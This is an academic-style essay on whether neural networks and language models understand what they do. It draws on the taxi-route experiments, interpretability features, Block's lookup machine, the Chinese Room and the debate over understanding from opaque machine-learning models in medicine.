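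Vafa and colleagues thought these tests were too easy. They imagined a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will almost always make a legal move, because columns are hardly ever full. Checking one move at a time can't distinguish this program from one that tracks how full each column is.

In their own tests, Vafa and colleagues compared longer continuations. If two taxis have reached the same intersection by different routes and are going to the same destination, the same onward routes are open to both. The researchers measured how often a network allowed the same continuations in both cases (the same-place score in the table). They also tested the networks with detours, sometimes replacing the turn a network had chosen with another legal turn.

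| Training routes | Location recovered by probe | Same-place score | Valid routes, no detours | Detours at 1% of turns | Detours at 10% | Detours at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 92% | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 38 turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of routes that long would include at least one detour. About the same share of the network's routes failed, so a single detour seems to have been enough, in most cases, to make a route fail. In this respect the network resembles the driver with memorised lists more than the one with a map.

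Even a planner that used only shortest routes should score 1, not the network's 0.10, because the most efficient way onward from an intersection doesn't depend on how the taxi got there. A network trained only on shortest routes could learn which turns are efficient without learning every legal turn. That might excuse its low scores on another of Vafa and colleagues' tests, which checks whether a network can tell different situations apart.

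Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that the third network's routes implied. They used 6,400 of its routes and a program that added a false street only when no real one would fit. The map contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. Mistakes at individual turns couldn't explain this, because when the researchers added errors to correct routes at the same rate, the map drawn from them was much closer to the real one.

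All of these scores except the probe's come from the networks' outputs. The same-place test and the detours exposed the problem without a look inside the networks, so the experiment supports using demanding performance tests as well as studying mechanisms. It also shows that robustness is limited as evidence, because the network trained on random wandering coped when it met detours at half of its turns, yet it got the same-place test wrong half the time and its map was a jumble.

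Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in language models. GPT-4 solved every one of their puzzles about the seating of three people when the clues settled the answer. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, its judgements about which further clues were possible usually differed between the two sets. It scored 0.21 for consistency, and the other models scored between 0.08 and 0.53. All of these models are now well out of date.

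### Concepts, facts and principles in large models

Beckmann and Queloz sort findings like these into three kinds of understanding, each with its own type of mechanism. Conceptual understanding means connecting the many appearances of one thing, such as different descriptions and photographs of the same bridge. State-of-the-world understanding means connecting concepts into facts, or keeping track of a changing situation, as the Othello network does. Principled understanding means replacing a collection of facts with a rule that generates them. Beckmann and Queloz's main example of this is modular addition.

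The best-known evidence for concepts in large models is a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model since replaced by newer ones. Large models seem to store more concepts in a layer than the layer has neurons, so each neuron usually helps represent many of them. Adly Templeton and colleagues separated the concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds a layer's numbers from a much longer list of numbers, with a penalty that keeps most of the list at or near zero. Each number on the list represents a candidate concept, or "feature".

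One feature in the model responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in pictures and in text in several languages, and its strongest responses occurred only when the bridge was present. Researchers used a technique called steering to set the feature to ten times its normal maximum. The model then described itself as the bridge when asked about its physical form.

Steering shows that the feature can affect what the model writes, but it is weaker evidence about what the feature does in ordinary use, because the model never reaches such extreme values by itself. Removing the key frequencies from the addition network was a better test because it measured the effect on the network's normal task. Researchers also disagree about how far sparse autoencoders find features that a model uses. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that some apparent features may be statistical artefacts, and one 2025 paper reports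 that the method can find interpretable features even in transformers with random weights.

The taxi networks illustrate Freeborn's warning that a successful probe doesn't show that a network uses what the probe finds. Probes could usually find the taxi's location, but the networks still allowed different continuations after two routes to the same place.

Small networks may also be poor guides to large ones. The addition network was trained on only one operation, while arithmetic is a tiny part of a language model's training text. Nikankin and colleagues found in 2025 that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", such as neurons that respond when one of the numbers falls within a certain range. Researchers at Anthropic traced how a Claude 3.5 model added 36 and 59. One mechanism estimated the total at roughly 92, another computed its last digit, 5, and a third computed its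 last two digits. Combining these results gave the correct answer, 95.

Some of the small networks' methods reappear in larger ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku detects when a line is about to end by rotating its representations to compare the number of characters written so far with the width of the line. This is quite close to the geometry of the addition network, though counting characters is also a narrow task. Both Claude models are much weaker than those of late 2026, which may well do arithmetic differently.

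Beckmann and Queloz call a large model a "motley mix" of mechanisms that vary greatly in quality and often work on the same task at once. A 2025 study by Merullo and colleagues supports this. They removed the parts of a model's weights that mattered only for a few inputs. The model then got worse at reciting text and at answering factual questions from memory, but largely kept its ability to reason logically.

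A good mechanism may also be outweighed by a worse one. Researchers studying how models judge arguments found a circuit that responded to an argument's logical form, but circuits that responded to how plausible the statements were often outweighed it. As a result, the models were less likely to accept valid arguments about absurd things. People make this mistake too, but Beckmann and Queloz think people are better able to notice when they are relying on a rule of thumb and override it.

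This mix of mechanisms weakens the inference from performance to understanding, because a correct answer may come from any one of them or from several together. It equally weakens the inference from failure to a lack of understanding, because a model that rejects a valid but absurd argument about apples may still contain the circuit that would have judged it correctly.

### Why networks often end up with a patchwork

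Freeborn's definition of understanding rules out memorisation. To make this testable, he asks whether the system's answer stays about the same when something irrelevant changes:

answer(s) ≈ answer(s′)

Here *s* is a situation and *s′* is the same situation with irrelevant details changed. Vafa and colleagues' same-place test fits this pattern, since the streets a taxi has already taken don't affect which streets it can take now. The network trained on shortest routes did very badly by that standard. Freeborn thinks the addition and Othello networks do understand their targets in his sense.

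He also requires the system to derive its answers itself. A researcher's probe may reveal the board, but the Othello network itself has to use the board to predict moves. The whole working system counts as the one that understands, including the fixed rules that turn moves into inputs and turn outputs into predictions.

It is sometimes unclear how much of a system's success is due to the trained network. Freeborn fitted two models to Tycho Brahe's late-sixteenth-century observations of Mars. The first drew smooth curves through the planet's positions in the sky and captured real patterns in them, but gave no orbit. The second assumed that Mars moves along an ellipse and obeys Kepler's laws, so it only had to find the orbit's measurements. It put the orbit's eccentricity, a measure of how far it departs from a circle, at about 0.096. The modern value is 0.093. Freeborn accepts that much of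 Kepler's insight was already built into the second model. Its success is therefore better evidence that its designer understood orbits than that its trained part did.

Freeborn calls the usual result "fractured understanding", a collection of locally reliable pieces with no common principle. He gives three reasons why it should be common:

- **Availability:** large networks can fit the same data in many ways, and many of those are patchworks. Their ability to memorise random labels is an extreme example.
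- **Discoverability:** training improves a network by small steps, which tend to reach a solution that works case by case before one that covers everything.
- **Stability:** once a patchwork gets the training cases right, the loss gives the network almost no reason to reorganise.

On this view, a single general mechanism should emerge only when something works against these tendencies. Freeborn identifies two conditions in the addition experiment: weight decay, which constantly pushed the network towards simplicity, and a task that has a simple rule. He suggests more tentatively that giving each number its own symbol also helped, since language models often break numbers into pieces. He expects larger networks to remain patchworks if nothing else changes.

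The contrast with arithmetic in language models fits this explanation but can't establish it, because the two cases differ in size, data, training and the way they represent numbers. The taxi experiment suggests that the variety of the training data also matters. The network trained on random wandering did much better on the same-place test than the others. It also had far more data, 91 million routes compared with 2.9 million for the network trained on shortest routes. But the network trained with altered street lengths had 31 million routes and scored no better than the one with 2.9 million, so quantity alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

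Kumar and colleagues (2025) compare networks that have the same output but very different internal organisation. As Freeborn describes their view, ordinary training can split an ability into disconnected and redundant fragments, which then become entangled with fragments of other abilities. They call this a "fractured entangled representation".

No test of answers can distinguish two networks that give the same output for every input. Their internal differences should still matter when someone tries to change them. Kumar and colleagues expect the entangled fragments to make it harder to adapt one ability without disturbing another. Tamir and Shech's measure of robustness depends on how much further training a network needs for a new task, so it might detect a difference that a test of answers would miss.

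## Whether understanding requires more than performance

Two systems could give the same answer to every possible question, even if one uses a single general rule and the other uses thousands of stored cases. Some researchers would say that the two understand equally well, while others would say that only the first understands anything. Because they disagree about what understanding is, they also disagree about what a good test score could be evidence of.

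### A table and an equation

Chen and colleagues sort the possible views into two core accounts. An ability-based account holds that a system's understanding consists in what it can do. A model-based account holds that it consists in something inside the system, such as a representation that matches the structure of the target. Either account can require a particular causal history, in which the system got its ability or model through the right kind of contact with the target. Either can also require conscious experience.

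In their main example, two systems predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP stores measured distances for a finite list of times. EQUATION calculates the distance from a formula:

d = ½ × g × t²

Here *t* is the time and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. The formula ignores air resistance, so it can give wrong answers for falls that the table gets right. On one assessment, LOOK-UP is right 83% of the time and EQUATION 76%.

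Two imaginary scientists accept these figures but still disagree. Dr Benchmark thinks scoring well is at least part of understanding, and so concludes that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. Dr Decode thinks a score is only indirect evidence of understanding, and prefers EQUATION because it contains the relationship between time and distance.

Now suppose the table has entries only for whole seconds, and someone asks about 2.5 seconds. EQUATION gives 30.6 metres, but LOOK-UP gives no answer.

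| Account | Every time tested is in the table | Some times are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ability-based | LOOK-UP understands better if it scores higher | EQUATION understands better, because it can answer new questions |
| Model-based | EQUATION understands better, whatever the scores | Same verdict, with more evidence for it |
| Causal history also required | Depends on where each system's numbers came from | LOOK-UP may understand only the falls it has on record |
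| Conscious experience also required | Neither understands unless it has experiences | Same verdict |

A small number of questions about missing times would change Dr Benchmark's mind. If the assessment had 100 questions, adding ten about missing times would lower LOOK-UP's score to 83/110, or about 75.5%. EQUATION would then be ahead, provided it did as well on the new questions as on the old ones.

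LOOK-UP's designer could respond by making it average neighbouring entries. Ignoring air resistance, the entries for two and three seconds are 19.6 and 44.1 metres, so its estimate for 2.5 seconds would be about 31.9 metres, which is 1.2 metres too far. With an entry for every tenth of a second, the error would shrink to about a centimetre. This improved table could beat the equation for every ordinary fall on Earth. But it couldn't be used to work out how far something would fall in two seconds on the Moon, whereas anyone using the equation can change *g* to 1.6 and get 3.2 metres. According to the philosopher James Woodward, our talk of "seeing" how things are connected stems from the ability to answer such what-if questions. An ability-based account that gives these questions enough weight would still favour EQUATION, so the verdict depends on which abilities count.

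Even if understanding is an ability, a test score is usually only evidence of it, because the ability extends to cases that nobody has tested. Chen and colleagues ask whether EQUATION, if it predicts falls in a vacuum well, understands falling objects in general or only medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum. If understanding instead depends on having an internal model, the system must also use that model. We would hesitate to say that someone understood Newton's law of gravitation if they kept misapplying it, even if a brain scan showed that their brain encoded it. Similarly, the taxi networks often failed to use their record of their location.

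### A machine that looks up conversations

The best-known argument against defining understanding by performance uses a lookup table. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagined programmers who list every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one side's remarks all make sense. The list is enormous but finite. When someone types a sentence, a machine searches the list for conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the person replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and prints its fourth.

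The machine responds sensibly whatever anyone types, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking in advance. He compares it to Jones, who plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once. We stop admiring Jones's chess once we learn that he is copying each grandmaster's moves against the other. By intelligence Block means having thought or reason at all, so his argument applies to understanding as well.

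Block concludes only that some internal processes rule out intelligence. He allows that Martians could process information very differently from us and be just as intelligent. This conclusion is too weak to support a model-based account, because he doesn't say which processes are good enough. He suggests that his machine lacks a certain "richness", perhaps involving general principles of learning and problem-solving, but wishes he could say more.

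One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block supposes there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation uses about 100 of them. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, worked out how long such a machine could keep a conversation going. At 200 words a minute and about five bits of information per word, speech carries β ≈ 16.7 bits per second. The number of possible conversations lasting *t* seconds is then about 2^(βt), and the machine needs at least one bit of storage for each. If a spherical store of radius *r* can hold αr³ bits, the longest conversation it can handle is

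t = log₂(αr³) / β

Each extra second requires about 100,000 times as much storage. Shieber first assumed an unrealistically high density of one bit per Planck volume, which is vastly smaller than an atom. At that density, a store with a radius of 6.9 billion light-years would hold enough answers for about 37 seconds, and making the radius ten times larger would add less than a second. The machine also cannot fetch answers faster than light travels, which reduces the limit to about 27 seconds. A store one mile in radius that held a trillion bits per cubic centimetre would hold enough answers for 5.6 seconds.

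Block and Shieber can both be right. If a machine that takes its replies from a complete table of conversations is logically possible, then understanding doesn't consist in sensible conversation. But a long, sensible conversation is still excellent evidence that the speaker isn't using such a table if the machine is physically impossible, because the likelihood of a table-based system producing that conversation is practically zero.

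Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024), in *Do Zombies Understand?*, reach a similar conclusion by a shorter argument. They argue that people can produce infinitely many meaningful texts and a physical machine can memorise only finitely many, so there must be texts on which it fails. But Block had already pointed out that people are finite too, and nobody could get through a test lasting 500 years, so a table would need to cover only the conversations a person could have in a lifetime. Shieber's calculation avoids this problem because it shows that a table could not cover even half a minute of conversation.

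His result doesn't rule out a system that combines some stored cases with clever shortcuts. Block suggested such a hybrid, designed to perform only as well as most people. Language models seem closer to this hybrid than to a complete table, because researchers have found a mixture of mechanisms inside them.

Other critics doubt that the behaviour of Block's machine would be faultless. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues that the machine's use of language is enough to show that it lacks intelligence, without any appeal to its inner processes. One possible sign is that the machine can't discuss events after the programmers made their list. Block thinks the programmers could get round this by having it imitate someone like Robinson Crusoe, who has been out of touch for years.

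### Differences with no observable consequences

Leyton-Brown and Shoham define understanding only in terms of a system's answers. They base this definition on a principle of the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who proposed in 1878 that our idea of a thing is no more than our idea of its practical effects. They argue that if a system behaves in every way as though it understands, we should accept that it does, and that we learn nothing more about whether it understands by examining its internal workings.

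Leyton-Brown and Shoham also complain that sceptics' demands are too vague to test. A sceptic may say that a machine has no semantics, meaning that its symbols don't stand for anything to the machine. Leyton-Brown and Shoham ask whether linking its words to entries in a database of facts would be enough. This is a fair challenge, because no one can check whether a machine has semantics if the sceptic can't say what would count as having it.

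But Peirce's principle covers all practical effects, and a system's answers are only some of them. Two networks that give identical answers may respond very differently when an engineer retrains one ability or repairs a fault. Jones's method also has practical effects, since he could not keep playing well if one of the grandmasters left. A pragmatist can therefore care about how a system works without believing in a hidden essence of understanding. Leyton-Brown and Shoham could add questions about retraining and damage to their tests, but they would then be testing much more than the answers the system gives in its current state.

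A difference with no practical effects at all is hard to find outside thought experiments. Even Block's machine would differ from a person in size, energy use and how it responded to losing part of its memory. The pragmatist argument is strong against requirements that nobody could ever check, but much weaker against a model-based account whose defenders say what they expect to find inside the system.

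### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) responded to some researchers' claim that programs that answered questions about simple stories literally understood them. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burnt to a crisp and storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, the program would answer no, though the story doesn't say so.

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. The rules identify symbols only by their shapes and tell him which to send out in response to others. Unknown to him, the symbols he receives are stories and questions, and those he sends out are answers as good as a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding,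 however good the answers.

The most common reply is that Searle is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know what any of the symbols meant. Others suggest putting the program in a robot with a camera and moving limbs. Searle responds that the camera would only send him more symbols, and he wouldn't know that they came from a camera.

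In 2009 the computer scientist Hector Levesque argued that Searle's answer about memorising the rules fails. He considered a simpler room, where the required behaviour is easier to specify, and argued that even this behaviour needs the appropriate mental qualities. To illustrate this kind of argument, suppose the person in the room has to add up lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. A book that gave the answer to every possible list would need about 10²⁰⁰ entries, so any book that fits in the room must contain a method of adding. Someone who memorised that book would have learned to add, even if they didn't know it was called addition.

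Searle could accept this and say that Chinese is different. Adding is a matter of handling numerals correctly, whereas the Chinese word for "hamburger" is about hamburgers, and the rulebook doesn't include that fact. His argument would then depend on what connects words to things, not just on his following rules.

Searle's view of evidence is closer to Tamir and Shech's than his conclusion suggests. He agrees that if a robot behaved like a person in a wide range of situations, it would be rational to credit it with thoughts about the world, "pending some reason not to". But he thinks we would have such a reason if we learned that a formal program accounted for the behaviour. Anyone whom the Chinese Room doesn't persuade can agree with Searle that performance is defeasible evidence of understanding, but deny that knowing a system runs a program defeats that evidence.

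### Form without meaning

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system that learns only from text can't learn what the text means. In their view, meaning connects words with something outside language, including what speakers intend to communicate. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate one islander so well that the other doesn't notice. Then a bear attacks the second islander, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus can't help because it knows nothing about bears or sticks.

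A bad answer reveals that the octopus doesn't understand, so the story doesn't show that something could answer every question well and still understand nothing. Language models learn from far more text than two islanders could ever exchange, and they now easily answer the kind of request that the octopus fails.

*Large Language Models Understanding* (Nissani, 2025) gives a version of the argument that doesn't depend on models making mistakes. Nissani imagines two communities whose worlds are so different that they have no concepts in common. By coincidence, they have the same number of concepts and use the same words with the same probabilities in every context. For example, "blick" and "dree" might mean "snow" and "cold" in one world, and "magnetic storm" and "loud" in the other. Texts from the two worlds would look alike. A language model learns only which words tend to follow which, so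 nothing it has learned determines whether "blick" means "snow" or "magnetic storm". Nissani concludes that language models can't understand what they say.

His example shows that patterns among words don't determine what the words refer to. But the model's training text came from only one of the two worlds. According to Chen and colleagues, some philosophers argue that a model's words refer to things because the people who wrote its training text were connected to those things. People today rely on similar connections when they talk about Napoleon, whom they never met. On this view, a model trained on the first community's text uses "blick" to mean snow.

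Chen and colleagues give another example in which history seems to matter. An AI therapist has learned about a patient called Alex over many conversations. Conversations with a different Alex, who is similar in the relevant ways, would have left the system in the same internal state. If we want to say that the system understands the first Alex and not the second, the reason can only be its history.

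Critics reply that reference also requires sensory contact with the world, or an intention to communicate. Another difficulty is that the right history is easy to acquire. LOOK-UP's measurements are directly connected to falling objects, and a printed biography is directly connected to Napoleon, but the biography understands nothing. A model's words may therefore inherit their reference without the model understanding them.

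Nissani also says that current language models have no internal representations of concepts. The feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet is evidence against this, though researchers disagree about how much such features show. Nissani's description of training applies only to text, but Keller and Eisenmann (2026) point out in *Understanding Large Language Models* that many of the most powerful models now process images and sound too.

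A lack of contact with the world can show up in performance. Keller and Eisenmann describe a psychological puzzle in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the question is what that person will think is inside. GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, could solve such puzzles but often failed when the bag was transparent. In 2025 Pi and colleagues found that many mistakes of this kind disappeared when the text stated what the change implied, such as that the person could see the contents. The models had apparently missed a fact about transparent bags that people learn by looking, but that a sentence of text could often supply.

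Keller and Eisenmann defend the possibility that language models have genuine cognition. Their opponents argue that training rewards a model only for predicting the next word, so memorised patterns explain its behaviour better than understanding does. Keller and Eisenmann think this argument rests on misconceptions about optimisation. The modular addition network supports their view, since it learned a general method from a simple training objective. Their reply removes one reason for denying that models understand, but doesn't by itself show that they do. Keller and Eisenmann ask only that researchers take the possibility seriously without ignoring how much models differ from people.

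### The requirement of a mind

The definitions Tamir and Shech draw on mention a thinker or a person, so they consider the objection that a machine without a mind has no understanding to measure. They offer three replies.

They first say that AI researchers already talk about machine understanding, so it is useful to find out whether this talk has a technical basis or comes from our tendency to see human qualities in machines. That is a good reason to measure the factors, but it leaves open whether understanding requires a mind.

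They next reply, using the example of the gate for cats, that separate measurements can show that a machine has some aspects of understanding even if it has no mind. But if understanding requires a mind, a network without one doesn't understand even partly, however good its scores are. It only shares some features with things that understand, as a stage fire can have the light, smoke and crackle of a real fire without burning.

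Tamir and Shech also suggest that insisting that understanding requires a mind risks begging the question against machines. It does beg the question if someone requires a mind only because the requirement excludes machines. Searle isn't doing that, because the Chinese Room is meant to show independently that a program isn't enough for understanding. Dropping the requirement without argument would beg the question in favor of machines, particularly since the definitions from which Tamir and Shech take their factors include it.

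If a mind is necessary, the probability that a system understands can't be higher than the probability that it has a mind:

P(understands, given the score) ≤ P(has a mind, given the score)

Suppose that understanding requires a mind, and that we think there is a 5% chance that a certain network has one. Then even a perfect score can't raise the probability that the network understands above 5%, unless the score is also evidence that it has a mind. Performance seems to be such evidence in other people. Searle's critics raised that comparison, and he replied that the issue is what we attribute to other people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do.

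"Having a mind" could mean having beliefs and other states that represent the world, or it could mean having conscious experiences. Goldstein and Stanovsky think that many disputes about language models are really about conscious experience. They define functional understanding of a task as doing it at least as well as a human expert, and conscious understanding as doing so while also having subjective experience. They imagine Z, a chatbot that excels on every possible language test, apparently without experiencing anything. Z has functional understanding by definition. If it really has no experiences, it lacks conscious understanding, and no language test could reveal this. Some people would reply that no system could do so well without experiences, in which case such scores would be evidence of consciousness.

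The claim that understanding requires experience is more plausible for some things than for others. Chen and colleagues quote the philosopher Stephen Turner's example of a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is. The mother means that her daughter hasn't had certain experiences, not that she can't define the word. Chen and colleagues suggest that even here, experience may be needed to build an internal model of love without being part of the understanding. It is much harder to see why telling cats from dogs, the sort of practical task that concerns Tamir and Shech, should require any particular feeling. Consciousness wouldn't be enough for understanding, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* observes, a robot might be as conscious as a dog and still not understand human language.

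### Tamir and Shech's premises on each account

Tamir and Shech's argument has three premises: their factors are signs of understanding in people, researchers can measure the counterparts of these factors in networks, and signs of understanding in people are also evidence of it in machines.

An ability-based account supports all three as far as performance is concerned. On this account, understanding is an ability, and tests of reliability and robustness sample that ability. The ability to sort cats from dogs is the same whether a child or a network has it. The relevance and structure of a system's information matter only if they help predict how it will perform on untested cases.

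On a model-based account, the internal factors come closest to what understanding is. The premise about measurement is then doubtful, because the usual scores often don't show whether a network uses a well-organised model of its target. Performance is still evidence of understanding, because some tasks are very hard to do well without such a model. The strength of that evidence depends on the task and the test, as the contrast between the addition and taxi networks showed.

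If understanding also depends on causal history, the three factors are not enough, because a system could have the same scores whichever Alex it had talked to. Even if all three premises were true, we would still need to know how the system was trained. This extra requirement is often easy to meet. For example, a classifier that learned from labelled photographs of cats has the right kind of connection to cats, and its developers can usually show that it does.

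Tamir and Shech's factors are weakest as evidence of machine understanding if understanding requires conscious experience. The factors may still be signs of understanding in people, and researchers may still be able to measure their counterparts in networks. But those counterparts would be evidence that a network understands only if performance or internal structure were also evidence that it has experiences, and Tamir and Shech don't argue that it is. Without that evidence, researchers could still say which of two networks is more reliable or better organised, but not which one understands more.

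## Whether people come to understand phenomena through reliable models

Scientists who use a network to forecast storms may hope it will help them understand storms better, whether or not the network itself understands anything. But this is difficult because they usually can't follow how the network reaches its forecasts.

### Opaque models and link uncertainty

Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that people can understand a phenomenon by using a model they can't follow. She holds that the main limit on understanding is link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the model's opacity.

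She begins with a model simple enough to run with coins on a checkerboard. Thomas Schelling used it in 1971 to investigate whether individuals' preferences about their neighbours could alone make neighbourhoods racially segregated. Two types of coin represent people of two races, and empty squares represent vacant homes. A coin stays put if at least 30% of its neighbours are of its own type, and otherwise moves to the nearest empty square. A coin with eight neighbours therefore needs only three of its own type to stay put, yet the board still ends up segregated.

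This model is easy to follow, but in 1971 it couldn't explain why any real city was segregated, because nobody had evidence that such preferences led people to move. It provided only a how-possibly explanation, an account of how segregation could come about. About 20 years later, researchers found limited evidence that these preferences do affect where people live. Sullivan points out that this evidence made the model more useful for understanding real cities, whereas knowing more about its programming would not have.

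She thinks the same is true of deep networks, and compares three that are about equally opaque. One classifies photographs of skin as showing melanoma or a harmless mole, and its developers reported that it outperformed dermatologists. Doctors already have extensive evidence linking a mole's appearance to cancer, so link uncertainty is low. She thinks this network can help doctors understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy. Its developers trained it mostly on white skin, so this help doesn't extend to everyone.

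Another network, Deep Patient, predicts illnesses from medical records. Its developers trained it on the records of more than 700,000 patients and tested it on 78 medical problems. It was good at predicting schizophrenia, which doctors find difficult to predict, but had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes. The developers suspected that this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so whether a patient has had the test reveals little about whether they will develop the disease. If so, the network was tracking doctors' decisions to order tests as well as signs of disease. Sullivan thinks that Deep Patient can suggest hypotheses about why people become ill, but that researchers need trials or long-term studies to find out which are true.

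The third network predicted people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five photographs each of a gay person and a straight person, it correctly identified which was which 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that exposure to hormones before birth affects both sexual orientation and facial features. But they acknowledged that many of the features it used were cultural, such as grooming and the way people pose for dating profiles. Other research also counted against the theory. Sullivan concludes that the network provides no understanding of why people differ in sexual orientation, despite its accuracy.

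She doesn't claim that people can understand something through a model about which they know nothing. If all we knew about Schelling's model was that it turned mixed boards into segregated ones, it would explain nothing. Engineers know more than that about a deep network, because they know how they trained and tested it. They can also make a saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that most affected its classification. Such a map might show that a network distinguishes wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, which would make the network useless for learning about wolves.

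### The relationships in the data

In *Understanding from Deep Learning Models in Context*, a companion to their *Synthese* paper, Shech and Tamir (2023) argue that studying a network's hidden layers can improve people's understanding of a phenomenon, because it can reveal how the network organises relevant information. The same layers could therefore provide evidence about both the system's understanding and ours. For instance, if a network trained on pictures of chairs represents size and angle separately, that might indicate how well it understands its task and might also show researchers how the pictures vary.

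Shech and Tamir also divide both of Sullivan's main ideas in two. Sullivan counts everything about how a model does its job as implementation, from the programming language to the features a network relies on. Shech and Tamir reserve "implementation irrelevance" for details that make no difference to the subject, like the choice of red or blue ink for a map. The order of neurons in a hidden layer is one such detail, because swapping two of them along with their weights leaves every output the same.

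A subway map has to show correctly how the lines connect, or passengers will get lost. Which features a neural network relies on is similarly important. But Shech and Tamir argue that people can sometimes do without knowing even details like these, which they call "functionally approximate irrelevance". For example, if several ways of analysing a network all pick out the same features as most important, people need to know less about exactly how it arrives at its estimates.

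Sullivan, in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, replies that there is no difference in kind here, because what is relevant depends on what someone wants to understand. The programming language is irrelevant to why cities become segregated, but it may be very relevant to why a program keeps crashing. This seems right, but the distinction can still be useful. Doctors who want to understand melanoma can ignore the programming language, but they can ignore which features the network uses only if they have some other assurance that those features are suitable.

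Shech and Tamir also divide link uncertainty into two parts. There may be too little evidence that the model has an empirical connection to its target. There may also be what Shech and Tamir call unintended representational uncertainty, where the data and the model may fail to represent what people want to understand. More data of the same kind can help with a weak empirical connection, but not if the data are about the wrong thing.

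### Why asthma looked like good news

Sullivan gives an example of data that represented the wrong thing. Medical researchers built a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients were at risk of dying. It was very accurate, and it classified patients who also had asthma as low-risk. They were low-risk only because of how hospitals already treated them. The researchers also wanted the network to help doctors plan treatment, and for that purpose the low scores were dangerously misleading.

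Some invented numbers show how a correct prediction could do harm. Suppose that 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma die. With the same care, 15% of those with asthma would die, but hospitals give them extra care, which reduces this to 5%. The hospitals' records then support the estimate

P(death | asthma, extra care) = 0.05

but a doctor deciding whether a patient needs the extra care has to know

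P(death | asthma, ordinary care) = 0.15

A network trained on the records would correctly predict a 5% risk. It would be reliable in Tamir and Shech's sense, and testing it on thousands more patients from the same hospitals would only confirm this. But if the hospitals stopped giving extra care to everyone the network rated low-risk, the death rate among their asthma patients would triple.

A test of robustness could reveal the problem. At a hospital that gave everyone ordinary care, the network would predict a 5% death rate for asthma patients and the actual rate would be 15%. But there may be no such hospital. Doctors could instead enter the same patient's details twice, once with asthma and once without, and see that asthma lowered the predicted risk. They wouldn't have to look inside the network, but they would have to think to test asthma and know enough about pneumonia to find the result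 suspicious.

### What to expect from a model

Shech and Tamir propose that people use a machine-learning model to understand the relationships among the features that the data represent. They would say that the network got something right, because asthma was associated with a lower risk of death in the hospital records. They think it is inappropriate to expect the model also to provide a causal explanation of why a feature is predictive.

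Sullivan accepts that this is sometimes the right description, but objects that it makes the model itself the thing to be understood. Scientists usually use relationships in data to understand something else, such as why people die of pneumonia. In her view, a model can lead people to an explanation without being one, and the explanation also depends on outside evidence that connects the model to the world. She therefore thinks most machine-learning models provide only how-possibly explanations, which suggest causes that further research must confirm.

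Her objection is a little unfair, because the lower death rate among asthma patients is a fact about patients, not about the network, though a much smaller fact than the researchers wanted. The two sides also agree that a predictive model doesn't establish what causes what. They disagree mainly about whether the research that follows counts as getting more understanding from the model or as a separate achievement that nobody should have expected the model to provide.

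The discussion appeared in *Scientific Understanding and Representation*, a collection in which pairs of contributors comment on each other's work. Sullivan's chapter argues that how much opacity matters depends partly on people's values, for instance when they decide whether to accept a model. In the last reply, *Expecting Too Much from Our Machine Learning Models*, her opponents defend their more modest view of what the models are for. According to Khalifa, Lawler and Shech's *Introduction to the edited volume “Scientific Understanding and Representation”*, the reply distinguishes between the epistemic risk of drawing a false conclusion from a model and the practical risk of acting, or failing to act, on that conclusion. It argues that epistemic risk is not a special problem for machine learning.

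In the pneumonia case, concluding that asthma protects people would be an epistemic failure, and withdrawing treatment from asthma patients would be a practical one. The reply is right that a doctor could make this mistake without deep learning, by drawing the same conclusion from a simple table of death rates. But opacity makes the mistake harder to catch. The surprising figure for asthma would be easy to see in a table, whereas someone would have to search for it in a network that uses hundreds of inputs.

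### Whether a correct prediction explains anything

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart objected in 2022 that Sullivan's conclusion depends on what she means by understanding. People can plausibly get good predictions and promising ideas from a network they don't understand. But to understand why a phenomenon occurs, they need something close to the actual explanation, and Räz and Beisbart argue that our poor understanding of networks hinders this. For example, they point out that Deep Patient can help explain how it is possible to predict many illnesses from medical records, but this explains why prediction succeeds rather than why any illness occurs.

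They also find a gap in Sullivan's comparison of the three networks. Because the networks were equally opaque, comparing them can show that link uncertainty makes a difference, but it can't show that opacity doesn't. Similarly, if three plants in the same dim room grow differently because they get different amounts of water, that doesn't show that plants don't need light.

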